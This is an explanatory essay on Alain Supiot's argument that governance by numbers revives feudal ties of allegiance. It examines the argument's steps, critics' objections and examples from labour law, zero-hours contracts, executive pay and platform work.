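# Alain Supiot's argument that governance by numbers revives feudal ties of allegiance

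## What does Supiot mean by governance by numbers and by allegiance?

Alain Supiot is a French scholar of labour law and legal theory. His book *La Gouvernance par les nombres* (2015), which grew out of two courses he taught at the Collège de France, examines what happens to law when the people who run companies and states steer by measurable targets instead of general rules. Supiot calls this use of targets governance by numbers, and he argues that it has a paradoxical outcome. Once a law that applies equally to all no longer protects people, their only solution is to "pledge allegiance to someone stronger", as he writes in the English edition, *Governance by Numbers* (2017).

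Supiot uses "allegiance" to mean a bond in which the weaker party serves the aims of the stronger and receives support or protection in return. He finds such bonds today between employers and employees, between companies, and between states and international bodies, and describes them in the terms of feudal law.

### A thesis older than the book

Supiot's feudal comparison started with contracts rather than numbers, in his essay *Les deux visages de la contractualisation* (2007). The Victorian jurist Henry Sumner Maine had held that legal systems develop from status to contract, moving from duties people are born into towards duties they choose. Supiot agreed that contracts were multiplying, but he saw in this both a dismantling of common rules and what his subtitle calls a "feudal rebirth". He found ties of dependence behind many of the new contracts.

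Supiot did not present the idea as new. In a footnote he credited 1997 remarks on the "re-feudalisation of France" by Pierre Legendre, a French legal historian on whom he draws throughout, and José Lefebvre's 2006 collective volume on the hypothesis of neo-feudalism. The oldest item in the note is Supiot's own 1987 article on Durkheim and French neo-corporatism.

*The public–private relation in the context of today's refeudalization* (Supiot, 2013) then presented the argument in English, rebuilt around the relation between public and private law. In spring 2014 Supiot devoted a course to it, "Les figures de l'allégeance" (the figures of allegiance), with a lecture on *The resurgence of government by men* (2014) midway through. The book came out in 2015 and Saskia Brown's translation in 2017. The Collège de France announced the second French edition in *Governance by the numbers* (2020).

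Supiot reused several pages from one text to the next almost word for word, including the key definitions, but his explanation for the return of feudal ties changed. In 2007 he attributed it mainly to contract, with targets playing a small part. By 2014, in the course summary he published in *État social et mondialisation*, he argued that governance by numbers had undermined the rule of law and that personal dependence was resurfacing as a result. He had therefore made the feudal diagnosis before he settled on its present explanation, so a reader could accept the diagnosis and still doubt the cause.

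### Law above the bargain

Supiot uses Roman law to describe the order that is supposedly giving way. The jurist Ulpian, quoted near the opening of the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings, divided the study of law into two "positions": public law, which concerns the state of the Roman commonwealth, and private law, which concerns the interests of individuals. Supiot reads these as the vertical and horizontal positions of a single body, whereas lawyers today usually treat them as two separate bodies of rules. On the horizontal plane, private persons adjust their interests to one another. Law, rather than the will of the strongest, governs these dealings only as long as public institutions stand firm above them.

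Those institutions are also responsible for what nobody can calculate. Ulpian placed sacred things, priests and magistrates under public law. Supiot suggests that the modern equivalent of the sacred things is a legal system's founding prohibitions, and he points to constitutions that forbid amending their protection of human dignity. Much of what nobody can calculate is more ordinary. Two traders can work out whether a sale will be profitable only if somebody else has already settled who they are, what each owns and whether a promise is binding. Supiot makes this point in the summary of his 2012–13 course and in *État social et mondialisation*, and attributes it to the classical liberals, who in his view never imagined a market without a state to support it.

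Employment, his own field, illustrates this division. Because labour law has already put the worker's physical safety beyond negotiation, an employer and a worker can bargain over hours and wages as though labour were a commodity. If safety were negotiable too, the worker would be bargaining over his own body, and the fiction that he sells only his labour would collapse.

Supiot calls such a rule heteronomous, meaning that it comes from outside the parties and they cannot bargain it away. Heteronomy is the opposite of autonomy, yet he regards the heteronomy of law as the first condition of autonomy, because two people can deal freely with each other only if neither can rewrite the terms on which they meet. Such a rule needs a third party to uphold it, whom he calls the guarantor. *Governance by numbers in the modern day* gives the example of a childhood quarrel, which stays short of a fist-fight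 as long as both children can turn to a parent. For adults, sacred texts and declarations of rights have supplied the common reference. In each case the guarantor's authority rests on truths that nobody can demonstrate, such as equal human dignity, which the law upholds whatever differences biologists or sociologists may find between people.

Government by laws is an order in which everyone is subject to the same general and abstract laws, under a guarantor who stands above individual wills and interests. In modern times, that guarantor has been the state. A regime can issue many laws without meeting this definition. In his lectures, Supiot follows the American legal historian Harold Berman in reserving "rule by law" for regimes that use law merely as a tool, including Soviet planning. The English translation of his book, however, uses "rule by law" to mean government by laws itself.

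### The same job under a rule and under a target

Under both governance by numbers and government by laws, rules are meant to come from an impersonal source rather than the will of the powerful. A law imposes external limits on what people may do, whereas governance, Supiot writes, starts from their freedom and seeks to programme it, so that each person adjusts to the norm by calculating his or her own advantage.

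Under a rule, a bank employee works from nine to five, five days a week, with an hour for lunch. She opens accounts, takes deposits and checks loan applications against a list of conditions. Because her hours and tasks are known in advance, she and her manager can both tell at five o'clock whether she has done what she owed. A manager who wants an eighth hour of work needs a basis for it in the contract or the law.

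Now suppose the bank gives her a target of twenty savings plans a month and leaves the method to her. A screen shows her running total. Halfway through the month she has sold seven, three fewer than she needs to be on course, so she starts calling customers in the evening without being told to. She ends the month with twenty-two sales, and the bank makes that her target for the following month. Because the target moves with her results, she can never work enough to fulfil her obligation for good.

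Supiot argues that in the second arrangement, the two meanings of "objective", an aim and an impartial judgement, merge. The number of plans sold is both the employee's aim and the measure of whether she has worked well. He also sees no third party in the arrangement. He grants that it appears to have three terms (objective, action, evaluation), but he thinks these come down to a person facing an indicator.

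On 4 September 2012 a court in Lyon barred the Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud, a regional savings bank, from using a system that continually compared branches with branches and employees with their colleagues. Officially the bank set no target. The only aim was to do better than the others, and staff could follow every salesperson's results live on their screens. The judges observed that employees could not know at the end of a day whether they had worked properly, because that depended on how everyone else had done. The case is an extreme example of governance by numbers, but it also shows that a rule imposed from outside, here one about employees' health, was still strong enough to stop the system. Supiot closed his 2012–13 course with the judgment and presented it as an example of law resisting.

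The pattern also applies to whole states. In March 2012, 25 European governments signed a treaty on budgetary discipline that combines a numerical objective for public finances with a correction mechanism that starts automatically when a country strays too far from its path. Supiot comments that such states have to react to data in real time more than they have to comply with legislation. Yet the draft he was discussing also allowed the EU's Court of Justice to fine a country that failed to comply, so governance by numbers still relies on law to make its figures binding.

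Supiot places Soviet planning halfway through this shift. The plan was already justified by calculation, but citizens still received it as a command from above. Governance by numbers removes both the command and the visible superior. Supiot argues that an order without a guarantor cannot last on calculation alone, and that dependence on particular persons makes up for what calculation cannot provide. He sees this dependence as feudal, but he does not equate governance by numbers itself with feudalism.

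### The feudal bond

He calls an order built on such dependence government by men, and takes the contrast with government by laws from Chinese political philosophy. A person's legal position in this order depends on ties to particular others. Supiot describes a network in which each member must behave as his place requires, serve the interests of those he depends on, and be able to rely on the loyalty of those who depend on him. A guarantor still exists, but he now upholds the bonds between people instead of the laws. Such an order can do without a sovereign state, but then nobody takes separate charge of what cannot be calculated, so it enters private dealings and the line between public and private blurs. Most political systems contain something of both orders, with one dominant. Supiot gives imperial China as a rare example of a true mixture.

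Government by men has taken several forms, including the ritual order of Confucian tradition. The one that matters most for European institutions is feudalism, a word whose meaning historians dispute. Supiot follows Marc Bloch, the French medievalist who published *La société féodale* in 1939, in observing that ties of dependence in the medieval West had legal force as well as a basis in power and custom, so a man could hold his lord to them.

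The basic tie was vassalage, which Supiot defines as a very particular type of contract with a personal and a real element ("real" in the legal sense of concerning a thing). The personal element is one person's submission to another. A free man submitted through homage, the ceremony in which he declared himself another's man; for a peasant, submission could mean serfdom. The real element is the grant of a good that carries duties towards the grantor. The vassal received a fief and the serf a servile holding. Historians commonly reserve the word "vassal" for those who did homage. Supiot's broader usage places the knight and the serf under one structure, though they had very different chances of refusing the bargain.

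The real element presupposes a form of property unfamiliar to modern owners, in which land was nearly always held from somebody else. The tenant had the use of the land (*dominium utile*), the lord kept a superior right over it (*dominium eminens*), and the tie between the two men followed the land. Supiot sees this division returning in intellectual property. The buyer of a protected object owns it physically, but the holder of the patent or copyright keeps rights over it wherever it goes. The comparison fits the property much better than the people, because buying a patented machine doesn't involve swearing loyalty to anyone.

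Commercial contracts that place one business inside another's operations come closer to the full pattern. An ordinary contract obliges a party to give something, do something or refrain from doing it. Supiot's essay describes a newer kind that also obliges one party to behave as the other expects. A company lets a smaller firm run part of its trade. The smaller firm accepts the company's controls, and in return the company undertakes to keep it reasonably viable. This arrangement combines submission, a grant with obligations attached and some protection. The example leaves open how easily the smaller firm could have declined the contract or could leave it, and a dealer that can choose among several suppliers is not much like a vassal.

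Supiot also distinguishes between a sovereign and a suzerain at the top of such a network. A sovereign holds supreme power and exercises it directly over every subject, which is why the concept has been central to the theory of the state since Jean Bodin in the sixteenth century. A suzerain commands only his own vassals and must go through them to reach their vassals. In the 2007 essay, Supiot describes the French state as moving from sovereign towards suzerain. It used to run public services directly, but now it increasingly entrusts them to private operators supervised by independent authorities whose members it appoints, so its control is only indirect. However, a parliament that can change the operators' terms by statute is still more than a suzerain, and Supiot himself says only that the state resembles a sovereign less and less.

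Supiot uses "refeudalisation" for the hypothesis that a type of legal structure that nation states had displaced is reappearing in new forms. He denies in the essay, in the article and twice in the lecture summary that this means a return to the Middle Ages. He compares the history of law to sediment, in which old categories lie buried and can resurface with new effects, as citizenship did between ancient Athens and the Maastricht Treaty. Feudal orders have also differed each time they arose, and Japan's was unlike medieval Europe's in many respects. He therefore uses the concepts of feudal law to analyse the institutional upheaval commonly called globalisation.

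## Why would rule by calculation end in personal dependence?

Supiot has to show that governing by targets causes feudal ties, because a modern contract could resemble a feudal bond for other reasons. He develops this causal argument across the 2013 article on refeudalisation, the lectures of 2013–14 and the book. It has six steps, some much better supported than others.

### 1. Law and calculation share an ideal

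Supiot traces the ideal of impersonal rules to Plato, who imagined a city where the law ruled over men. Governance by numbers keeps this ideal, but the rules no longer come from a law above the citizens. Society is treated as a machine with its rules already built in, so experts only have to find them and let them run.

Supiot supports this step with a history of ideas. In the eighteenth century, David Hume named three "fundamental laws of nature": stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. Two centuries later, the economist Friedrich Hayek cited them to defend a self-regulating market order. Supiot points out that all three belong to private law. He argues that Nazi racial biology and Soviet scientific socialism shared the belief in built-in laws, since both regimes claimed to have discovered the true laws of society.

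In *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique*, the French statistician Jacky Fayolle (2016) asked what the people who produce the figures should make of Supiot's argument. In a second text, *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l'histoire*, he complains that the argument is somewhat deterministic, because it seems to treat today's performance indicators as the only possible outcome of bookkeeping, censuses and the use of probability in court. The complaint is fair, but the rest of Supiot's argument requires only that calculation is displacing law now, however that came about.

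### 2. Law becomes a tool of individual interest

If society already contains its own rules, a law imposed from above can at best help it run. Supiot therefore thinks that governance by numbers does away with heteronomy, or rule by such a law, and leaves law as an instrument. Kashiura (2019), in *Do governo democrático à governança pelos números*, quotes Supiot's example of what is lost, which is set in the old market square in Brussels. Around the square stood the town hall, whose officials checked weights and measures, and the houses of the guilds, which vouched for the quality of the work. The law courts lay outside the square and had different rules. If the law of the market had applied there too, the judges could have sold their verdicts.

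Supiot's modern evidence is mostly legal. He cites the French budget law of 2001 as part of a wider effort to run public administration with private management methods. He also argues that the European Union treats the social functions of its member states as exceptions to economic freedoms, which courts must interpret narrowly. These examples are evidence that the purpose of public law has changed, but they don't show that binding public rules have disappeared.

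Market reforms have relied on strong states. Poul Kjaer (2018), in *From the Private to The Public to the Private*, argues that public and private authority have grown together, and that Western states now have more regulatory capacity than ever. The post-war state could set up general unemployment schemes, while today's state can also write an action plan for each unemployed person and regulate workplaces down to the smallest detail. In a review of Supiot's book, *un essai original d'analyse juridique*, Michel Bourdeau (2017) notes that neoliberals set about changing the law because their "spontaneous" market needed a suitable legal framework.

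Supiot has a partial reply in the lecture summary. He rejects "privatisation" as an inadequate term, because using it concedes that a legal order could consist of private law alone, and he prefers to speak of a hybrid of public and private. His complaint would then concern the purposes public power serves rather than its extent. That position is defensible, but an unemployed woman who has to follow an action plan still faces a rule that is heteronomous by Supiot's own definition.

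Fayolle agrees that indicators impoverish public action when officials detach them from the information behind them, and that law must come first. But he points out that French planners after 1945 relied heavily on national accounts and forecasts while the welfare state was growing. Social insurance itself works by spreading risks over large numbers of people. Supiot concedes in the book that quantification advanced together with the project of a uniform and universal law, so calculation has at times strengthened the kind of order he says it destroys.

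Supiot's best answer comes near the end of the book, in pages Fayolle quotes with approval. Supiot writes that worship of the law can be as disastrous as worship of numbers, and that people affected by a binding figure should be able to dispute how others produced and interpreted it. Fayolle fully accepts this principle but rejects Supiot's further demand that social scientists count only what they can count exactly and never derive general laws from partial measurements. That demand would rule out much of econometrics, and it isn't needed for the argument about dependence. The useful part of Supiot's criticism of numbers concerns figures that people must obey and cannot challenge.

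Kashiura objects from the opposite side. He says Supiot denies that the market is natural but never asks whether law and the state are. Kashiura follows the Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis, who derived the form of law from commodity exchange, so he doubts that law could ever control the market from above. His objection is only half right, because Supiot presents the state as one Western arrangement among others and lists ritual and religious orders as alternatives. But Supiot does treat the need for some kind of guarantor as universal. He takes that idea from Pierre Legendre's work on institutions, and no analysis of statutes or judgments could establish it.

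### 3. People choose their law, or make their own

Once law is an instrument, people can choose the law that suits them. Supiot calls this having "a law for oneself", and he has good evidence for it. In the *Centros* case of 1999, a Danish couple had avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement by registering their company in Britain, where it did no business. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which the Bank discontinued in 2021, ranked countries by the burdens their rules placed on firms. In Supiot's view, the reports presented national laws as competing products.

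In his admiring review, *La Gouvernance par les nombres*, Francis Maupain (2017) singles out this part of the book for its relevance to the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose standards are supposed to regulate competition between countries. The ILO and the unions did have one success, when their pressure led the World Bank to drop its indicator on the rules for employing workers.

Supiot is less reliable on the limits of the case law. In *Laval* (2007), the European Court ruled against Swedish unions that had blockaded a Latvian builder's site to make the company sign a collective agreement. In *Viking*, decided the same month, unions opposed a ferry company's plan to reflag a Finnish ship in Estonia. The Court recognised a right to strike and allowed unions to restrict a company's freedom of establishment if they could show that this was necessary and proportionate to protect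 workers. Supiot, however, says that the Court outlawed strikes against relocation in principle.

These cases also show that companies, more than employees, choose which law applies, because a company can register abroad far more easily than its employees can move to a country with better labour law. The company's choice has effect only because a court compels the country whose law it avoids to respect that choice, so law shopping weakens one general law by enforcing another.

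"Oneself as law" goes further, making individual will the source of the rule. One of Supiot's examples is the theory of efficient breach, which some economists of law defend. Suppose a seller has promised goods for 100 euros to a buyer who values them at 120. A second buyer offers 150. The seller can break the promise, pay the first buyer 20 euros in compensation and still come out 30 euros ahead. The first buyer has lost nothing financially. Supiot objects that a promise then binds only as long as keeping it is profitable. Even this theory needs a guarantor, though, because the first buyer can count on the 20 euros only if a court will award them.

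His other main example is weak. In *K.A. and A.D. v. Belgium* (2005), a case about extreme sexual violence, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that criminal law could not in principle intervene in consensual sexual practices. Supiot takes the judgment to have turned the enjoyment of another person's suffering into a human right. But the men who brought the case had continued after the woman withdrew her consent, and the Court let their convictions stand.

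### 4. Without a guarantor, others become friends or enemies

Supiot claims that a society without heteronomy is doomed to civil war. In the lecture summary, he argues that neither love nor interest is enough to hold people together. They also need a guarantor, and when they stop trusting it, each group sorts the others into friends and enemies. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist whose constitutional theories the Nazi regime drew on, considered that distinction the essence of politics.

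Supiot points to countries whose states have collapsed or no longer act as guarantors as evidence, but he names none in the summary. The comparison is loose, because a state that manages its hospitals by indicators still has courts, police and a civil registry. Supiot also says that mass unemployment and poverty feed religious and identity conflicts. This is plausible, but it means that poverty explains much of what he attributes to the loss of the guarantor.

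As a counterexample, Kjaer cites the jurist Eugen Ehrlich's study of Bukovina, a province of the Austro-Hungarian Empire, which found people living largely by local custom alongside the official law. Kjaer believes that most of the world's population still lives under such local orders, with state law as a thin layer on top. Weak state law evidently doesn't have to lead to hostility. Supiot could reply that custom and ritual are guarantors too. That would save the principle, but he would then have to show that governance by numbers destroys these guarantors as well as weakening the state.

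### 5. An older legal structure can revive

Schmitt is also associated with the state of exception, in which a ruler suspends ordinary law to deal with a crisis. Supiot recalls in the 2013 article that a decree of 28 February 1933 suspended the fundamental rights in the Weimar constitution. The Nazi regime never replaced that constitution with its own, so the exception became the foundation of the whole system. Supiot accuses Schmitt of ignoring whether a founding norm binds those in power. He argues that people who ignore this question can no longer tell a totalitarian state from one under the rule of law. He compares this to refusing to distinguish reason from madness because there are degrees between them.

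Supiot replies to Schmitt that a crisis of this kind need not end in an exception, because an earlier type of legal structure can revive when the current one gives way. He holds that only a limited number of types exist and that the losing type usually survives in traces. As precedents, he cites the feudal ties that grew up in Europe on the ruins of the Carolingian empire and in Japan after imperial power collapsed. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries the reverse happened, as sovereign states rose and feudalism declined. Supiot asserts the limit on the number of types without demonstrating it, and the precedents establish only that a revival is possible.

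Medievalists have cast doubt on the feudal precedents. Elizabeth Brown argued in a 1974 article, *The Tyranny of a Construct*, that "feudalism" forces very different arrangements into a single system, and she wanted historians to drop the word. Susan Reynolds concluded in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) that historians had projected the link between vassalage and landholding back onto the early Middle Ages from the writings of later lawyers. On her account, the law of fiefs developed from the twelfth century onwards, as governments became more bureaucratic and law became a profession.

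Supiot comes closest to a reply when he remarks that feudal systems have taken a different form each time. This partly answers Brown, since Supiot doesn't need every feudal society to look alike. It is a weaker answer to Reynolds, who questions whether the personal and real elements went together at all in the period when central power was weak. Supiot could use the lawyers' fief as a model and compare modern contracts with it, because a structure that jurists worked out on paper is still a legal structure. But he would then lose much of the historical support for expecting such bonds when the centre weakens.

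Kjaer doesn't discuss Supiot, but his history raises a further problem for Supiot's argument. He dates the real supremacy of public power to after 1945, and then only in a small part of the world. Before that, people in Europe and the United States bought public offices, guilds survived under new names, and the German Reich of 1871 let its landed nobility keep feudal privileges. More than a hundred formal international cartels existed when the First World War began. If Kjaer is right, feudal and private forms of power weren't dormant for centuries under government by laws.

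Supiot's wording is inconsistent here. He says in one passage of the lecture summary that the older type of government had never completely disappeared, and in another that the building of nation states had made the feudal structure disappear. Kjaer's evidence favours the first version. On that evidence, the present change looks more like the end of a few unusual decades than a resurgence after eight hundred years.

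### 6. The weak bind themselves to the strong

In the last step of the argument, people who can't rely on a common law pledge allegiance to the strong, and networks of these bonds replace common rules. Bourdeau and Supiot both describe the bonds as an immune system with which society reacts to the dead ends of governance by numbers. Governance by numbers continues alongside these ties of allegiance.

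The feudal image doesn't explain why the strong would offer protection, and sometimes they don't. A worker on a zero-hours contract has to be available without any promise of work, so she submits and gets little in return. The bond is mutual only if the stronger party needs something it can't simply order. A target creates such a need, because whoever sets it leaves the method to someone else and depends on that person's effort.

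Fayolle's account of Soviet statistics is the best historical evidence for this part of the argument, although he uses it to make a different point. The plan was supposed to run the economy by objective figures, but enterprises and ministries haggled over them until the system could not run without the gaps and distortions in the data. Much depended on a factory's position in that bargaining. Calculation did end in dealings between particular people, but these people had taken control of the numbers. Fayolle concludes that statistics had been enslaved as thoroughly as law.

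Supiot's own precedent is Nazi Germany. In the 2013 article, he writes that the good citizen had to anticipate the will of the Führer, who set goals to reach instead of rules to follow, and that loyalty to a person replaced obedience to law. Goals and personal allegiance do appear together in this case. But Germans in 1935 lived under a dictatorship that demanded loyalty and punished its absence, so they weren't choosing a protector because general law had faded away.

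The weak could also protect one another through unions, mutual insurance and elections, and nothing in the first five steps explains why they would seek protection from the powerful instead. Supiot's legal material suggests that one reason is that courts have limited mutual protection. *Laval* restricted what unions could do. In 2013 the French Constitutional Council struck down a law that let unions and employers choose a single health insurer for every company in an industry, which had allowed the whole industry to share its risks. Supiot calls the decision a political choice and notes that the EU's Court of Justice had been more favourable to such schemes.

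Adding this premise makes the argument stronger but narrower. People turn to more powerful people for protection when the law has removed ways of getting it from their equals, and a legislature or a court could restore those ways.

Bourdeau finds the second half of the book the most original but wishes Supiot had defined "allegiance" and the government of persons more precisely. The vagueness matters most when Supiot calls the network a feudal invention, since equals can form networks too.

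### Technofeudalism

A separate debate applies feudal language to digital platforms. The French economist Cédric Durand did so in *Technoféodalisme* (2020). According to a discussion of the book in the French journal Contretemps, platforms owe their power more to their position where flows of information cross than to the capital they invest. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism is over because rents collected by platform owners have displaced market profits.

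The critic Evgeny Morozov rejected this reasoning in a 2022 essay, *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*. He argued that technology companies invest and compete for profit as capitalists always have, and that capitalism has always relied on force and dispossession. Durand has replied. The dispute has since moved into French party politics, where Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leading figure of La France insoumise, has named Durand as a key intellectual reference. In September 2026, Louis Delamangue attacked Mélenchon and Durand in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism* from a Marxist position that still treats the relation between capital and labour as fundamental.

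All of them argue about rent and capital, whereas Supiot argues about legal form. A thoroughly capitalist company can bind its suppliers by ties of allegiance, so Morozov's objection largely doesn't apply to Supiot's argument. Large platform rents don't prove Supiot right either. A shop that pays a platform a commission on every sale may be paying rent in Durand's sense. For Supiot's comparison to hold, the shop would also have to run its business to suit the platform, and the platform would have to owe it some support in return. If the platform can remove the shop overnight and owe it nothing, the shop is dependent on the platform, but the platform is not its lord in Supiot's sense.

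## How do targets bind employees and managers to those above them?

Employment is Supiot's main test case, and in his lectures he starts with the First World War. During the war, governments and manufacturers learned to manage whole populations as an industrial resource. The war also led to the founding of the International Labour Organization, whose constitution called for "humane conditions of labour". Lawmakers reconciled these two legacies by letting unions and employers fight over wages, hours, safety and the right to organise, while leaving managers and engineers to decide how people worked.

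The post-war bargain, which Supiot calls Fordist after the car maker, rested on this division. An assembly-line worker sold a set number of hours and had almost no say in what she did during them. In return she got a steady wage and social insurance. Like the bank employee with fixed hours, she owed nothing more after her shift.

### From obedience to availability

Supiot argues that management by objectives removes this limit. An employee with a target has to mobilise herself for her employer's aims. She must be available, so the contract leaves open when and where she will work. It also leaves open what she will do, since she must be responsive and see what the target requires without waiting for an order. Supiot treats this commitment as the personal element of a new bond, the counterpart of the vassal's submission.

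Since 2000, French law has allowed companies with a suitable collective agreement to employ managers for up to 218 days a year without counting their hours. The managers are still entitled to eleven hours' rest a night and one day off a week, which leaves room for six thirteen-hour days a week. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and labour cases, has required since 2011 that the agreement keep the workload reasonable.

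Supiot's own evidence is the court's rulings since 1996 on changes to the employment contract. Before then, judges asked how much a change mattered to the parties. Now they distinguish the contract, which the employer can alter only with the employee's consent, from working conditions, which the employer can alter alone. A pay cut needs the employee's consent, but a new timetable usually doesn't, however badly it fits her life. Supiot concludes that by signing the contract she accepts such changes in advance. He adds that the court has treated some written clauses as mere information. In 2003, for instance, it held that naming a workplace in a contract does not in itself entitle the employee to stay there.

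These rulings leave more of the job open, but they have little to do with targets. For example, an employer can use the same power to move a cashier from mornings to afternoons, which is a traditional kind of order.

The appraisal interview is closer to what Supiot means. An employer who leaves the method to the employee has to check the result, and much of that checking is numerical. But in the interview the employee also examines her own performance aloud and explains where she fell short. Supiot sees this as an economic use of the old religious and judicial techniques of confession. He thinks it strengthens the employer's hold, because employees now internalize constraints and risks that used to be the employer's concern. He takes the spread of terms such as "stress" and "psychosocial risks" in health and safety law as a sign of this change.

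In *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix*, a long review of Supiot's book, the British labour lawyer Bogg (2019) highlights the contrast between a "subordinated" worker, who obeys rules, and a "programmed" one, who reacts to information. Supiot's contrast made Bogg warier of reforms he might otherwise have welcomed, such as the contracts built on discretion and good faith that British scholars proposed around 2000. Those contracts seemed to release workers from subordination, but Bogg suspects that workers who have absorbed their employer's metrics may end up enslaving themselves.

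Bogg has similar doubts about a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice required employers to record daily working time. He first saw it as a clear gain for workers, but then, with Supiot in mind, worried that it could justify wristbands that track people's movements. The worry is reasonable, but someone whose working day has no fixed end needs a count of her hours more than the assembly-line worker did, because recording them restores the limit that the target removed.

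### What the employer owes in return

Supiot points to rights attached to the employee's person as the real element, the counterpart of the fief. In 1992 the Cour de cassation held that an employer must adapt employees to changes in their jobs, and the legislature later extended this into a duty to maintain their capacity to hold a job at all. So a company that lets a typist's skills go out of date over fifteen years can't simply dismiss her for lacking current ones.

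Of Supiot's French examples, the Act of 14 June 2013 comes closest to a feudal exchange. It let employers and unions sign two kinds of company agreement that suspended parts of individual contracts. Under one, a company in serious difficulty could change pay and hours for up to two years if it promised not to make the employees concerned redundant. Under the other, a company could move employees to different posts or places, but had to take account of their family lives and skills. Supiot remarks that lawyers would once have called such duties "paternalistic". In his reading, the promise of a lasting personal tie was replacing a predictable exchange of time for wages.

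That promise lasted until 2017, when the French government replaced both types with a single "collective performance agreement". A company no longer has to be in difficulty to sign one, and the agreement need not include any commitment on jobs or family life. The company can still dismiss an employee who refuses the new terms. French law therefore kept the flexibility Supiot described but made much of what employees got in return optional.

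His other examples have a different weakness. A vassal who broke with his lord risked losing the fief, which gave him a reason to stay. Rights attached to the person are supposed to make leaving easier. Supiot himself says they make the worker less dependent on her job, and a French employee who resigns keeps the credit in her training account. Supiot also distinguishes duties an employer must perform itself, such as maintaining skills, from those it can discharge by paying an outside body. Only the first kind resembles a lord's obligation, since the second is closer to social insurance, in which a general law makes every employer contribute and the worker owes her employer no loyalty in return.

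Supiot complains that these collective schemes work badly. He notes that training rights have mostly benefited the people who need them least, with differences by sex, qualification and company size. He compares the newly "free" worker to a son in early Roman law whose father emancipated him as a punishment, and who lost the family's protection along with its authority. The comparison fits many people in insecure work, but it describes someone without a lord.

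### Zero-hours contracts

Supiot treats British zero-hours contracts, which promise no work at all, as the extreme form of the development he describes, in which workers are totally available. He reports 1.4 million such contracts in early 2014 and says 583,000 of them were a main job. The two figures come from different official surveys, so the smaller isn't part of the larger. Businesses reported the 1.4 million contracts, and one person can hold several. The 583,000 were people who said their main job was on a zero-hours contract.

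The second figure, which is the one to compare with today's, had more than doubled by March 2026, to a record 1.24 million people, according to *In limbo*, a study by the Work Foundation, a research institute at Lancaster University. Some of the growth may come from more people knowing the term "zero-hours contract". The ONS, Britain's statistics office, warned that this had probably happened during an earlier rise.

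These ties often last. Lancaster University's *Marked increase in the use of zero-hour contracts* reports that two-thirds of the 1.17 million people then on such contracts had been on them for over a year. But workers get little for staying. In a poll by the TUC (2026), the federation of British trade unions, two-thirds of zero-hours workers said they were not paid the last time their hours were cancelled.

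British courts have sometimes found no legal bond between a company and the people who depend on it for work. In *Carmichael v National Power* (1999), two women worked as power station guides whenever the company called them. The House of Lords held that they had no employment contract, because between tours the company had no duty to offer work and the women had no duty to accept it. The guides depended on the company economically but, unlike vassals, had no commitment from it that they could enforce.

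Zero-hours workers have a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay for the work they do, and since 2015 employers have not been able to stop them from working for others. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds rights to guaranteed hours, reasonable notice of shifts and payment for shifts cancelled at short notice. These rights do not take effect until 2027, and ministers had not decided important details when the Work Foundation published its study. Any resulting protection will come from Parliament and apply to every employer, so it will be an example of government by laws in Supiot's sense.

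### Executives and the share price

Managers have targets too, and Supiot thinks their position has changed as much as anyone's. In his lectures on economic democracy, he recalls the "managerial revolution" that the American writer James Burnham described in 1941, in which salaried managers had taken control of large companies from the owners. After the war, managers relied on employees' representatives to impose their plans for growth on shareholders. Germany gave employees seats on supervisory boards, France nationalised key industries, and American companies bargained with the majority union.

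From the 1980s onwards, shareholders took this power back. They had the support of agency theory, which holds that managers will pursue their own interests unless their pay aligns those interests with the owners'. Companies therefore introduced bonuses and stock options. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 500,000 shares at 40 euros each. If the price reaches 50, she can make five million euros, but if it stays below 40, her options are worth nothing. Her company has cash for either a training programme that will pay off in eight years or a share buy-back that should lift the price within months. Her options give her a reason to choose the buy-back, which the shareholders prefer, without being told to.

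Supiot says this pay ties executives to shareholders' short-term interests and sets them directly against ordinary employees. He calls this the enslavement of management to shareholders. Like the bank employee with her savings plans, the executive is free to choose how to work, but a number defines success.

It is harder to say who the manager's lord is. Shareholders in a listed company may hold their shares for only a few minutes, and they owe her no support. Executives have also had considerable influence over the boards that reward them. The American law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that many had used it to obtain generous pay only loosely connected to their results. The feudal analogy fits such executives poorly, since they would be vassals choosing their own fiefs. It better suits a company owned by a private equity fund, where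 a known owner picks the manager, grants her a stake and sets the terms on which she will profit from it.

### Direction by algorithm

In his last course (2018–19), Supiot turned to platform work, where he found the programming of workers "in all its purity". Employers used to model the worker on a machine that obeys commands, but he argues that they now model her on a computer, which pursues set objectives by reacting to signals. Uber steers its drivers with nudges, small prompts that influence a choice without ordering it, and uses an algorithm to monitor them through customers' ratings. It "deactivates" drivers who miss its targets rather than dismissing them.

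Supiot sees little new in the legal problem, however. In the 1960s, French food companies signed contracts under which they supplied farmers with materials, bought their produce and dictated how they worked. In 1964 the legislature excluded these contracts from labour law in exchange for minimal guarantees. The farmers received supplies and a buyer for their produce while submitting to the companies' control, so they fit the feudal pattern better than Uber drivers, to whom the company promises no rides. Their contracts also came long before the turn to governance by numbers that is supposed to explain such ties.

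Supiot expected the French legislature to protect platforms in the same way. A 2019 bill would have let them adopt a social charter and kept judges from using its contents as evidence of employment, but the Constitutional Council struck down the restriction on judges. In November 2018 the Cour de cassation had already ruled that a meal courier for Take Eat Easy could be an employee, because the company tracked couriers by satellite and penalised them. On 4 March 2020 it upheld a decision that an Uber driver was an employee. He could log on when he liked, but he couldn't set fares or build his own clientele through the service, and Uber could cut him off.

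Supiot claimed in the course that courts in every country concerned recognised platform workers as subordinate. That was already too strong, because a British tribunal had found in 2017 that Deliveroo's riders were not even "workers", a category with fewer rights than employees. In 2022 the Cour de cassation overturned a judgment in favour of a driver for the ride-hailing company Le Cab because there was not enough proof of subordination. French drivers have had to bring their own cases and rebut a legal presumption that people registered as self-employed are in fact self-employed.

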